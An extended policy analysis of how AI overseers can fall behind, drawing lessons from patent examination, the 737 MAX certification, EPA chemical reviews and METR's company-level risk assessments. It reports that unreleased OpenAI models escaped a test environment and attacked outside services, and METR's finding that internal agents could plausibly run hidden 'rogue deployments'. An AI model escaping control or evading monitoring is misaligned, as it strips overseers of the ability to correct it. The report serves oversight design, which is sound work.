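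A harder objection is that more grants may be better, because junior examiners might be too cautious and refuse good inventions. Frakes and Wasserman checked this by following inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application. After promotions that cut the time an examiner had for each application, the inventions that examiner approved were less likely to receive patents in the other two offices. That is good evidence that many of the extra patents were weak, though it doesn't identify which ones. Some practitioners reject the whole approach, and IPWatchdog, a patent news site, complained that the "bad patent" premise had damaged the American system.

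Patent examiners ran short of time because the patent office had hardly changed the hours it allotted to each application since 1976, though each year's inventions added to what an examiner had to search. Nobody could tell from reading a patent that its examiner had too little time, because examiners must give reasons for refusing an application but almost none for granting one. Researchers needed data on a million applications, along with personnel records, to show that examiners were rushed.

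The patent office had added two hours of examination time per application in 2010, about a tenth of the average. Frakes and Wasserman later proposed longer examinations, limits on repeat applications and changes to fees. The fees matter because, as Wasserman told the Senate, examination fees cover less than half the cost of examining, and the office depends on fees it collects only if it grants the patent. In 2019 they estimated that doubling examination time would cut the grant rate by 19 percentage points, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019).

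Their results also complicate the case for keeping evaluators longer. An oversight body gains little from retaining experienced evaluators if it halves the time they get for each evaluation because they are experienced.

### What the aviation regulator knew about the 737 MAX

Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in June 2012, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved it in March 2017. The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could move part of the tail to push the nose down without any action by the pilots. One MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and another crashed in Ethiopia 132 days later. MCAS had activated in both accidents, which killed a total of 346 people.

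The most detailed official account of how the FAA approved the software is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators. Like most aviation authorities, the FAA lets manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf. About 1,500 people at Boeing did this work. The FAA office overseeing them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's five aircraft programmes. Some of these staff were new and had little experience of judging whether an aircraft was safe.

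The FAA at first delegated acceptance of about 40 percent of the MAX's certification plans, and delegated more as the project went on. It initially kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own engineers, then delegated those too. The reviewers thought delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed involved, and believed that FAA involvement with MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

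Boeing had designed the MCAS software for steep turns at high speed. During the flight tests, Boeing extended it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive, but did not update some of the certification documents. The description of MCAS was scattered among revised versions of documents written for an older 737. The FAA received only a summary of the safety analysis, too late to influence the design. Boeing also removed MCAS from the draft flight crew manual, so the FAA group that decided what training pilots needed was not fully aware of it.

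The reviewers could not see what Boeing had told FAA staff in briefings, so some of the staff may have known more than the documents suggest. But the Department of Transportation's inspector general similarly concluded in 2021 that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) emphasizes Boeing's failure to brief the regulator adequately.

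The FAA was therefore short of both people and knowledge. Anyone who asked could learn about its staffing, and in its own interviews the agency had already found signs of improper pressure on the Boeing employees who did work on its behalf. Its ignorance of MCAS was much harder to see. The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, so the approval looked like any other. The first crash exposed part of the problem. The FAA ordered a change to the pilots' procedures nine days later, but grounded the aircraft only after the second crash.

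The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area. In its review, the FAA (2021) listed the software's reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue. Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, and the House Transportation Committee (2021) urged the FAA to implement it without delay. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but two remain listed as open. One of those two is to update the rule for modified aircraft so that it deals properly with new technology. According to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, a later audit of how Boeing builds the 737 and 787 again found weak FAA oversight (*Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*).

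The international reviewers found that the rule for modified aircraft worked for individual changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effect. A retesting rule for AI models has the same weakness if it is applied to each small update separately.

### An outdated standard that did little harm for decades

Aviation also offers a partial example of a regulator trailing its industry safely. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react to certain failures within three seconds. The assumption goes back at least to 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. As autopilots became more reliable, pilots had less reason to watch them closely, but the assumption did not change. Even so, the chair of the Joint Authorities Technical Review wrote that the existing standards had served the industry well for decades, and American airlines had lost only one passenger in an accident in more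 than ten years.

The most likely explanation is that safety seldom depended on those three seconds alone. Under good practice, including Boeing's own instructions, engineers were supposed to remove a hazard or design a protection against it before relying on the pilot. If a second sensor can override a faulty one, it doesn't matter much whether the crew takes three seconds or six. Aircraft designs also changed slowly enough for investigators to learn from one accident before the next design arrived.

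MCAS removed the other protections. It relied on a single sensor, and Boeing counted on the crew to correct a false activation. In one required test, Boeing allowed for three seconds of tail movement at 0.2 degrees a second, or 0.6 degrees. But MCAS could move the tail at 0.27 degrees a second, so a crew that took six seconds to respond would have faced about 1.6 degrees, 2.7 times as much as in the test. The standard had been out of date for years, and it became dangerous when a new design depended on it.

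An outdated AI evaluation can be harmless for the same reason. If a hacking test underestimates a model, but the developer also watches for attacks and closes suspicious accounts, the error may do little damage. But if the developer drops those safeguards because the model scored poorly, the test becomes the only protection.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

The largest difference between aviation and AI is speed. Boeing took 56 months to get the 737 MAX certified. At its 2026 pace of one release every 38 days, Anthropic would release about 45 models in that time. A reform like the one that followed the MAX crashes would arrive many generations after the model that prompted it.

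The drug study would also be hard to repeat with AI models. The corrected 2008 version used 314 drugs. Five AI companies releasing a combined four models a month would take about six and a half years to produce that many. If capability doubled every four months, it would double almost twenty times in that period, so data on the early models would be of little use for understanding the late ones.

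Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as a failure. Carpenter and colleagues chose drugs partly because withdrawals and safety warnings are unusually good measures of whether a regulator decided well. Even so, the two sides argued for years over which drugs had warnings. AI has no equivalent measure, since a developer may withdraw a model because it is dangerous or because a cheaper one has replaced it.

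Errors in AI oversight are also less likely to surface than errors in aviation or drug regulation. A plane crash leaves wreckage and flight data that investigators have the authority to examine. Doctors report suspected drug reactions, although they miss many. Someone who used an AI model to plan a crime has a strong reason to hide it, and the evidence may be in a company's private logs or, if the model's weights were published, on the user's own computer. An overseer that waits for such evidence before improving its methods may wait a long time, and for the gravest dangers, the first evidence could be a catastrophe.

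The findings about people under pressure are less affected by these differences, because they don't depend on how fast the product changes. The patent examiners searched less when they had less time, but their decisions looked the same as before. AI evaluators with a few days before a release face a similar temptation to check less, especially if a developer can go ahead unless they object. But they can call a hurried evaluation preliminary, as METR did with Claude Opus 5.5, whereas a patent examiner can't add such a note to a grant.

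The lesson of the MAX applies even more strongly to AI, because evaluators depend on developers for much of what they know. Even an honest developer can mislead an evaluator by describing last month's model, as Boeing's outdated documents described an earlier version of MCAS. An oversight body could ask for a single current description of each model that lists every change since the last examination, and decide for itself which changes to investigate.

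AI overseers also have an advantage over older regulators because they can examine the same model twice, under different conditions, without waiting for anyone to get hurt. A body that suspects its reviews are too short could pick some finished ones at random and give a second team four times as long to repeat them. If the second team overturned two of eight reviews, the best estimate would be that a quarter of the short reviews were wrong, with a 95 percent interval of about 3 to 65 percent. That result would justify repeating more reviews, although repeating them would not catch a danger that neither team had imagined.

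## What should happen when a review is unfinished

The more carefully an oversight body reviews each model, the more often a review will be unfinished when the developer wants to release. A fallback rule determines what the developer may do in the meantime, and therefore who bears the consequences of the delay.

| If the review is unfinished | Who bears the cost of the delay | Who is likely to notice the delay |
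|---|---|---|
| Release proceeds | People the model harms | Often nobody |
| Release waits | The developer and its customers | The developer, at once |
| Release proceeds within limits | The developer loses some sales, and the public runs some of the risk | The developer, with less urgency |
| Release proceeds with liability for harm | The developer, as far as victims can prove their case and it can pay | Perhaps nobody until someone sues |

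American chemical law offers a rare comparison between releasing and waiting, because Congress switched from one to the other in 2016.

### New chemicals before and after 2016

Under the old law, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. It could then start unless the EPA had found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) that the EPA made a formal finding on only about 20 percent of submissions. For the rest, the lack of a finding could mean that staff had seen no danger or that they could not tell. The Environmental Defense Fund (2016), a campaign group, wrote that when the EPA had too little information about a chemical, it typically dropped the chemical from review, and the company could then start making it.

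A missed danger could also spread beyond the first company. According to a U.S. Senate report on the reform, once a manufacturer had started production and told the EPA, other companies could make the same chemical without notifying anyone, unless the agency had restricted new uses. Publishing a model's weights can similarly spread a missed danger beyond the model's developer.

Since 2016 a company has had to wait until the EPA makes a finding and takes any action the finding requires. If the agency lacks information, it must issue an order that bans or limits the chemical. The deadline is still 90 days, but from 2017 to 2022 the EPA typically met it in less than 10 percent of the reviews it completed. Between 53 and 90 percent took more than 180 days. One in ten of the notices companies submitted in 2018 was still open in May 2022.

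The backlog has persisted. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, counted 446 new chemicals under review in early 2026, of which 409 had waited more than 90 days and 307 at least a year. A count of open cases exaggerates the typical wait because slow cases stay in it longest, but those 307 still exceed the 192 notices the EPA received in all of fiscal year 2024.

Companies could see the delay because they were kept waiting. They complained, and Congress sent in auditors. The delay is much harder to see in the EPA's own record of deadlines. A company may "voluntarily" suspend the 90-day clock, and the EPA obtained suspensions in almost all late cases, so it doesn't count those deadlines as missed. When it searched six years of data for late findings without a suspension, it found 22 and blamed data entry errors. The EPA could have formally extended the deadlines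 instead, but that would have required it to publish its reasons and risk a court challenge. It did so once, after a government shutdown. An AI overseer could avoid this problem by counting every day from submission, including days when the review is paused, regardless of who asked for the pause.

Review delays hurt manufacturers and their customers. Auditors interviewed 19 manufacturers for GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025), and 16 reported delays. Eleven said the process had harmed relations with customers, and six said it gave older chemicals an advantage over new ones. Nineteen companies are too few to represent the industry, but the advantage for older chemicals matters because industry groups argue that new chemicals are typically safer than those they replace. An environmental group said companies could shorten reviews by submitting complete information. The EPA partly agrees, since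 it found that late or missing information often forced staff to redo their assessments, adding months.

For six years, the industry's wait for reviews did not bring the EPA more money. Appropriations stayed roughly level while the agency's duties grew, and it estimated that its new chemicals programme had half the resources it needed. In June 2022 the new chemicals division had two human health assessors, whose work is critical to completing reviews. The National Law Review reports that the EPA had agreed to review the division's workload periodically, but its corrective actions were still pending in November 2025.

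The same law has the opposite fallback for chemicals already on the market, which companies can keep selling while the EPA reviews them. The agency finished nine of its first ten evaluations late, and by February 2023 it had proposed restrictions on only one chemical. The burden of that delay fell on people exposed to the chemicals. In 2020 the EPA moved about 15 percent of its new-chemicals reviewers to existing chemicals, which helped with the reviews of existing chemicals but lengthened the queue for new ones.

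The 2016 change therefore shifted the burden of delay and made it visible, but did not shorten the delay. GAO's audits don't estimate how much illness the longer reviews prevented, so they can't show whether the change was worthwhile.

### Bans that begin if the agency is late

In 1984 Congress tried a harsher fallback for hazardous waste. The EPA had taken until 1980 to issue its first rules under a 1976 law, and members of Congress had lost patience. *Congress in 1984* (Conner, 1984) describes a profound distrust of President Reagan's environmental officials. The new law set deadlines for the EPA to decide which wastes companies could still dispose of on land. If the agency missed one, a ban would begin automatically, under a type of provision lawyers call a "hammer".

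In *The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984*, Rosbe and Gulley (1984) explain how the bans grew stricter in stages. The deadline was 24 months for dioxin wastes and certain solvents, and 32 months for another group of dangerous wastes. If the EPA missed the deadlines at 45 and 55 months for the remaining listed wastes, a partial ban would take effect. Companies could still use a landfill if it met new technical standards and they certified that they had no practical alternative. Any listed waste still without a decision at 66 months would be banned completely. The EPA could postpone a ban for up to two years if there was nowhere else to treat the waste.

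Rosbe and Gulley doubted that the agency could keep to this timetable. But EPA (1990) announced the last of its five rules on 8 May 1990, exactly 66 months after Reagan signed the law. Some companies received extensions until 1992 because treatment plants were not ready.

That is impressive compared with agencies' usual record. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* cites a study that found agencies met only 27 percent of their legal deadlines for writing rules. The report considers hammers fairly effective but warns that they can produce hasty rules. In one case study, an agency working under a hammer neglected other duties, passed decisions to junior staff and arguably left too little time for scientific questions.

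Lipton (2026), in *Statutory Hammers*, argues that strict defaults also change how companies behave. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress wrote tough mortgage standards that would take effect unless a new agency issued its own. Lenders supplied detailed evidence, the agency adjusted the standards and nobody sued. For debit card fees, Congress set no default limit. Banks knew that defeating the regulator's rule would leave them with no limit, and litigation over the rule was still going on in 2026. Lipton, who works at the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, chose two cases that suit the argument, but the logic is sound. Lipton extends it to AI legislation, where companies would gain from every month of delay if Congress asked an agency to write rules and set no default.

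A hammer, meaning a default that takes effect if an agency misses its deadline, suits delays in writing rules better than delays in examining models. The EPA had to issue five waste rules in five and a half years, whereas a frontier regulator might face four model releases a month. Congress could, for example, ban the publication of weights for models above a certain level of ability until a regulator issued a testing standard. Food labelling law had a gentler version, in which the agency's draft rules would have become final if it took more than 24 months. That might work better for AI tests, since the draft would at least come from people who knew the subject. Either way, the threat only works on officials who dislike the default, because an official who wants the ban can get it by doing nothing.

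### Which rule AI developers face now

Most AI developers can release a model whether or not anyone outside has finished examining it.

| Arrangement | What happens without a finished outside review |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Release proceeds, and the AI Office can restrict the model later |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Release proceeds, and the developer must report serious incidents |
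| Illinois audits, due from 2028 | Auditors examine the developer once a year, whatever it releases in between |
| White House accord | Release proceeds, with no penalty for a late audit |
| US action on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 | Release waits until officials relent |
| Anthropic's release pause | Release waits until Anthropic is satisfied with its filters |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use in capabilities research waits, then proceeds |

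The EU's system comes closest to a limited release, though only after an investigation has begun. Christoph explains that a developer can offer commitments to reduce a serious risk, and the European Commission can make those commitments legally binding. A company that withholds information or access risks a fine of up to 1 percent of its worldwide turnover or €7.5 million, so stalling is risky. But the model may stay on sale throughout the investigation. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intends to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with developers. In its early cases against large online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings within months but imposed no fines in the first year.

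The American state laws mostly require developers to produce evidence rather than delay release. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require reports within 72 hours. Neither law makes release depend on an outside review, so neither creates a review that could run late. Illinois will add annual independent audits, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). At Anthropic's 2026 pace, a company would release nine or ten models between audits.

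Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, notes that the pledges in the White House accord are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and release a model in January, before the auditor had examined anything, without breaking its promise. The six companies also promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. By the same date they "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

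A draft bill in Congress would go a little further. Transformer reports that it would require frontier companies to have a licensed auditor but would not require them to follow the auditor's recommendations.

The US government has also made developers wait without any such law. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The American testing centre seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but Transformer found that the results had little apparent influence. The decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The block was plain to see, but it was much less clear what evidence would lift it, and that uncertainty gives a developer more reason to lobby than to improve its safeguards.

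Anthropic has since imposed two delays on itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Anthropic decides when the filters have improved enough to end the pause, while the 14-day wait, like the old chemical rule, expires whether or not anyone has learned anything. METR needs about two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation, so the wait could be useful if evaluators had access from the first day. The wait also applies to use inside the company, which rules about release do not cover.

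### The case for making release wait

The argument for a general rule of waiting has four premises:

1. A newly released model might cause severe harm that nobody can reverse.
2. A review has a good chance of finding the danger.
3. Holding the model back keeps the dangerous ability out of use.
4. The expected harm avoided is greater than the benefits lost.

The first premise is strongest when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can't recall them. A company can withdraw a model it hosts, so the premise would apply there only if the harm happened before anyone noticed, as it might in a large cyberattack.

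Whether to hold a model until its review is finished depends on how far behind the overseer is. Suppose a new model would be worth $100 million a month more to its users than the models already on sale. A two-month review then costs $200 million in lost benefits. Suppose also that the model has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model would cause $50 billion of damage in its first two months. The expected damage from releasing it at once is $500 million. A review that misses the danger only delays the damage by two months, so the review must catch at least 40 percent of dangerous models to be worth the wait. If the chance of danger is only 0.2 percent, the expected damage is $100 million, and even a perfect review isn't worth waiting for.

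These figures are invented, but they show that waiting for an incompetent overseer may be worse than not waiting. However, an overseer that has fallen behind may not know its own catch rate or how likely the model is to be dangerous.

The usual objection to the third premise is that if one developer waits and a rival releases an equally dangerous model, the public gains little and the cautious company loses customers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), writing about how governments might slow automated AI research, wants policies to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries. A law can address much of the problem at home by binding every company that sells in its market, but foreign rivals are harder to deal with. Still, if no foreign model in April was closer to the frontier than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI put eight months behind, American developers could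 all have waited two months and still released first. Waiting a year could have lost them that lead.

A more serious objection is that some harm happens before release. IFP describes how unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. No rule about release would have prevented this. Such a rule could make this kind of harm more likely, because a company that can't sell its best model may use it more heavily inside the company. IFP also worries that a widening gap between internal and public models would concentrate power in the leading company. A waiting rule would have to start at first internal use to meet this objection, and the overseer would need access much earlier.

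The benefits lost while a model is delayed bear on the fourth premise. They include the developer's profits, but also faster economic growth and cures for diseases, which IFP mentions. As with chemicals, the delayed model may also be safer than the one people use in the meantime.

Officials could also use an overseer's delay to block products they dislike. If a model can't be released until its review is finished, whoever controls the overseer's budget can stop it by leaving posts empty, without having to defend a ban. The EPA's shortages show that a queue can last for years even when nobody plans it, and the treatment of Mythos and Fable shows that political rivalries can affect access to a model. IFP warns against creating regulatory machinery that others are likely to misuse.

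Fees could make it harder to starve the overseer of funds. An examination of 12 person-weeks would cost about $80,000, based on IFP's estimate of what an evaluator costs. A developer losing even a small part of $100 million a month would be willing to pay several times that for spare capacity. The law would have to set the fee high enough and let the overseer keep it. Congress allowed the EPA to recover up to 25 percent of its costs from industry, but the EPA's first fee rule brought in only about 13 percent of a cost estimate that the agency called artificially low. Combining fees with strict deadlines would also put the overseer's reviewers under the same kind of pressure as American drug reviewers.

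Waiting is therefore most defensible for releases of model weights and for dangers that overseers can test reasonably well. Most overseers currently lack the capacity to make waiting the rule for every frontier model.

### The case for liability

Under a liability rule, the developer releases when it likes and pays for the harm its model causes. The rule is attractive mainly because a developer usually knows more about its model than any overseer does, and if it expects to pay for all the damage, it has to weigh the danger itself. In the example above, a developer that put the chance of danger at 1 percent would expect to pay $500 million in damages, so it would rather spend $200 million on waiting for a review or fixing the model. If it had good evidence that the chance was 0.2 percent, it would expect to pay only $100 million and would rightly release at once. A single waiting period for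 all models would delay the release in both cases.

Liability also creates no queue, so a slow overseer delays nobody, and nobody can block a model by cutting the overseer's budget. The rule covers harm before release too. Hugging Face is an identifiable victim of an attack traced to particular models, the kind of case courts handle well. Lawsuits can force companies to disclose what they knew, although a private settlement may keep it secret.

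The rule works best if liability is strict, meaning that the developer pays whether or not it was careless. If victims have to prove carelessness, a court must decide what reasonable care would have been, which requires the safety standards that overseers haven't finished writing.

Even strict liability fails when the developer can't pay for the damage. Suppose a release has a 1 percent chance of causing $50 billion in damage, but the company has only $5 billion. Its expected loss is $50 million, so it has no financial reason to spend $200 million on waiting. Smaller companies would have the weakest incentive to be careful. Legislators could require insurance for the full amount, and an insurer would want to see evidence before setting a price. But insurers have no long record of AI disasters to draw on, and they would need the same scarce experts as everyone else. If they refused to sell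 cover, the release would have to wait, and insurers would be acting as the overseers.

Victims must also be able to prove what happened. If they succeed in only half of cases, the expected bill falls to $250 million, which is still enough to make the developer careful. If they succeed in a third, it falls to about $167 million and the developer releases. Courts could multiply the damages in successful cases to make up for the failed ones, but that makes it more likely that the developer can't pay. The incident reports that California and New York require could help victims find out what went wrong.

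Financial incentives don't resolve some objections. Executives may sincerely believe that their model is safe, and the prospect of a lawsuit won't correct that belief if it is wrong. As with general law, no payment can compensate for a catastrophe. Fining companies for near misses, such as an escape or a failed attack that happened to do no damage, would help with both problems.

A law could also tie liability to review. A developer that released a model before its review was finished would face strict liability and have to carry insurance. After a favourable finding, it would be liable only if it had been careless. Developers would then have a reason to submit complete information early, and the extra insurance premium would show publicly how much the overseer's delay costs. The lighter liability should cover only the dangers the overseer tested and end when the finding expires. Otherwise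 companies would look for the quickest and shallowest review they could get.

### A limited release, worked through

Chemical law already allows a form of limited release. The EPA can let a company make a new chemical under an order that restricts exposure, and then issue a rule requiring other companies to notify the agency before they make or use the chemical in ways the order doesn't allow.

An AI version might work as follows. A developer submits a hypothetical model, Model Y, on 1 March 2027, and the oversight body has until 30 April to test whether it could help with computer intrusion or biological weapons. Meanwhile, the developer may sell online access to 2,000 organisations whose identities it has checked. Model Y must refuse requests in the two areas under test. The developer must limit the computing power per task to the amount the body uses in its tests, and keep records for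 the body to inspect. Customers may not resell access, and nobody may publish the weights. The developer's own staff work under the same limits, so the company can't avoid them by keeping the model to itself.

If the oversight body finishes the hacking tests by 30 April and finds no serious danger, it lifts the limits on that subject. If it finds a danger, the limits stay or the developer withdraws the model. If it hasn't finished, the limits also stay, and the body publishes the reason for the delay and the number of days since 1 March. After another month, the developer may pay for a second evaluator, which the body chooses.

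With the same invented figures as before, suppose that the limited release preserves 30 percent of the benefits and 5 percent of the risk. Over two months, users lose $140 million in benefits, and the expected damage is $25 million. If the review would catch any danger, the costs of the three choices are:

| Choice | 1 percent chance of danger | 0.2 percent chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once | $500 million | $100 million |
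| Wait two months | $200 million | $200 million |
| Limited release for two months | $165 million | $145 million |

Limited release has the lowest expected loss at the higher chance of danger and the second lowest at the lower chance, which makes it attractive to an overseer that doesn't know which chance is right. But this depends on how well the limits work. At a 1 percent chance of danger, waiting is better unless the limits remove at least 88 percent of the risk. A few stolen passwords, or prompts that bypass the model's refusals, might be enough to bring the reduction below that level.

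An overseer that has fallen behind can still check much of this. Ordinary security specialists can find out whether customers are who they claim to be, and whether a stranger can buy access from one of them, without deeply understanding the newest model. The overseer could spend the last week of February trying to get round the limits before anyone relied on them. It is harder to test the refusals, or whether the model itself will break out, as OpenAI's models did in July.

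## Assessing companies periodically instead of each model at release

Unfinished reviews pile up because every release starts a new one. An oversight body could instead assess the whole company every few months, regardless of what the company has released. Such an assessment covers the models a company uses only internally, incidents in which its models misbehaved, and the safeguards that should have caught those incidents. METR considers this much more promising than reviewing single models at release, at least for risks from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

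METR recommends that assessors analyse each company's internal incidents and consider whether training might be hiding evidence of worse behaviour. They would also assess whether the company's AI agents could do serious harm without getting caught, and measure how much AI is speeding up the company's own research.

### The first Frontier Risk Report

METR tried this approach at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how the pace of progress was changing. METR wrote a private report for each company, then one public report after the companies had decided which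 non-public facts METR could disclose.

The companies had no right to approve the public report or its conclusions. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments. But the companies could still influence the report in other ways. Until a company approved the disclosure of its information, it could leave without any announcement. If one of the four had left, the report would have covered the other three without mentioning it. Companies could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing fact was highly relevant to its conclusions.

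METR admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Customers would therefore learn little about which company had the weakest safeguards.

METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. METR expected rogue deployments to become harder to stop within months, so its conclusion was likely to be out of date soon.

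### One company in more depth

The second exercise, from 12 August to 29 October, covered only Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the team did not try the unreleased models. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in a separate evaluation.

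METR also asked narrower questions, which *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes as whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of the change was due to AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Even after eleven weeks of unusually good access, METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

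The access was more useful for checking what Anthropic had told the public. In August, Anthropic published a risk report saying that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. Brinsa describes a private version with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall.

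In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator who had only tested a model would have had much less evidence for these judgments.

METR's terms with Anthropic still varied that autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic redacted nothing.

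| METR's work | What a company could do to the text | What METR told readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | Edit it before METR signed off | That Anthropic had the chance to edit it |
| Review by Jurkovic and colleagues | Veto it or redact any part | That Anthropic redacted nothing and no conclusion changed |
| First Frontier Risk Report | Redact facts about itself | Redactions that METR thought highly relevant |
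| Second exercise | Redact any non-public information | Which conclusions depended on redacted evidence |

Because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence from the second exercise, METR published a table showing which important items it could and could not discuss. The items it could not discuss included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a serious argument because faster progress at rival companies would put overseers further behind. But a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing, and readers would be unable to tell the difference.

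### Evaluators inside the company

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more permanent arrangement in which the leading companies would place outside evaluators on their premises. He named METR as a suitable choice. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he supported the idea.

According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, speak directly to employees, and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people,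 with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can still require the team to redact some sensitive findings.

Brundage and colleagues, writing on behalf of AVERI, proposed four AI Assurance Levels that help show the value of such access. Level 1 is a time-limited audit. Level 2 goes deeper and is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4, which are not yet achievable, move towards continuous checking that could uncover even deliberate deception. Level 4 is meant to be reliable enough to support an international treaty.

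Working on site isn't enough for evaluators to reach the higher levels, because they can't rule out deception while the company decides which questions they may pursue. During METR's second exercise, Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

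Working inside a company also increases the risk of capture, in which overseers come to protect the company they are supposed to check. Evaluators may make friends there or hope for a job. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

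Evaluators can also depend on the companies they assess for money, and would find it hard to offend a very large client. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for embedded evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Accenture as also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Spread evenly, Anthropic's share would be at least $200 million a year, or 20 times the most that Congress appropriated for the American testing centre in fiscal year 2026.

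Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the best protection is to publish as much of the evidence as possible. Outside scientists could then judge whether the evaluators had done a good job, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. But if a company redacts most of the important evidence, outsiders can't easily tell a careful evaluator from a captured one.

### What a slow overseer gains

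The main attraction for an oversight body is that its workload no longer rises with each release. If it assesses N companies every T years, and each assessment takes W person-weeks, it needs:

person-weeks per year = N × W/T

METR's second exercise took about 27.5 person-weeks. At that rate, a body could assess five companies every six months with 275 person-weeks a year, or about five people working full time. In the earlier example, moderately thorough reviews of four releases a month took 11 people. If the companies began to release models twice as often, the body would need 22 people to review every model, but still about five to assess the companies.

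That comparison understates the staff needed for periodic assessments, because METR was studying the speed of progress and did little work on incidents or safeguards. If a full assessment took three times as long, the body would need 16 people. Periodic assessment would then save staff only if releases became more frequent.

Knowledge of a company also tends to last longer than knowledge of a model. Once evaluators have learned where a company records incidents, who can approve a release and which agents its monitoring covers, they can use most of this on their next visit. Their knowledge of how one model cheats may not apply to its successor. A reorganisation or a new training method would make some of their knowledge of the company outdated, but this would probably happen less often than every 38 days.

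A periodic assessment can also cover models that the company never releases, which an overseer that assessed models only at release would miss. METR recorded the date on which each model became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could place released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

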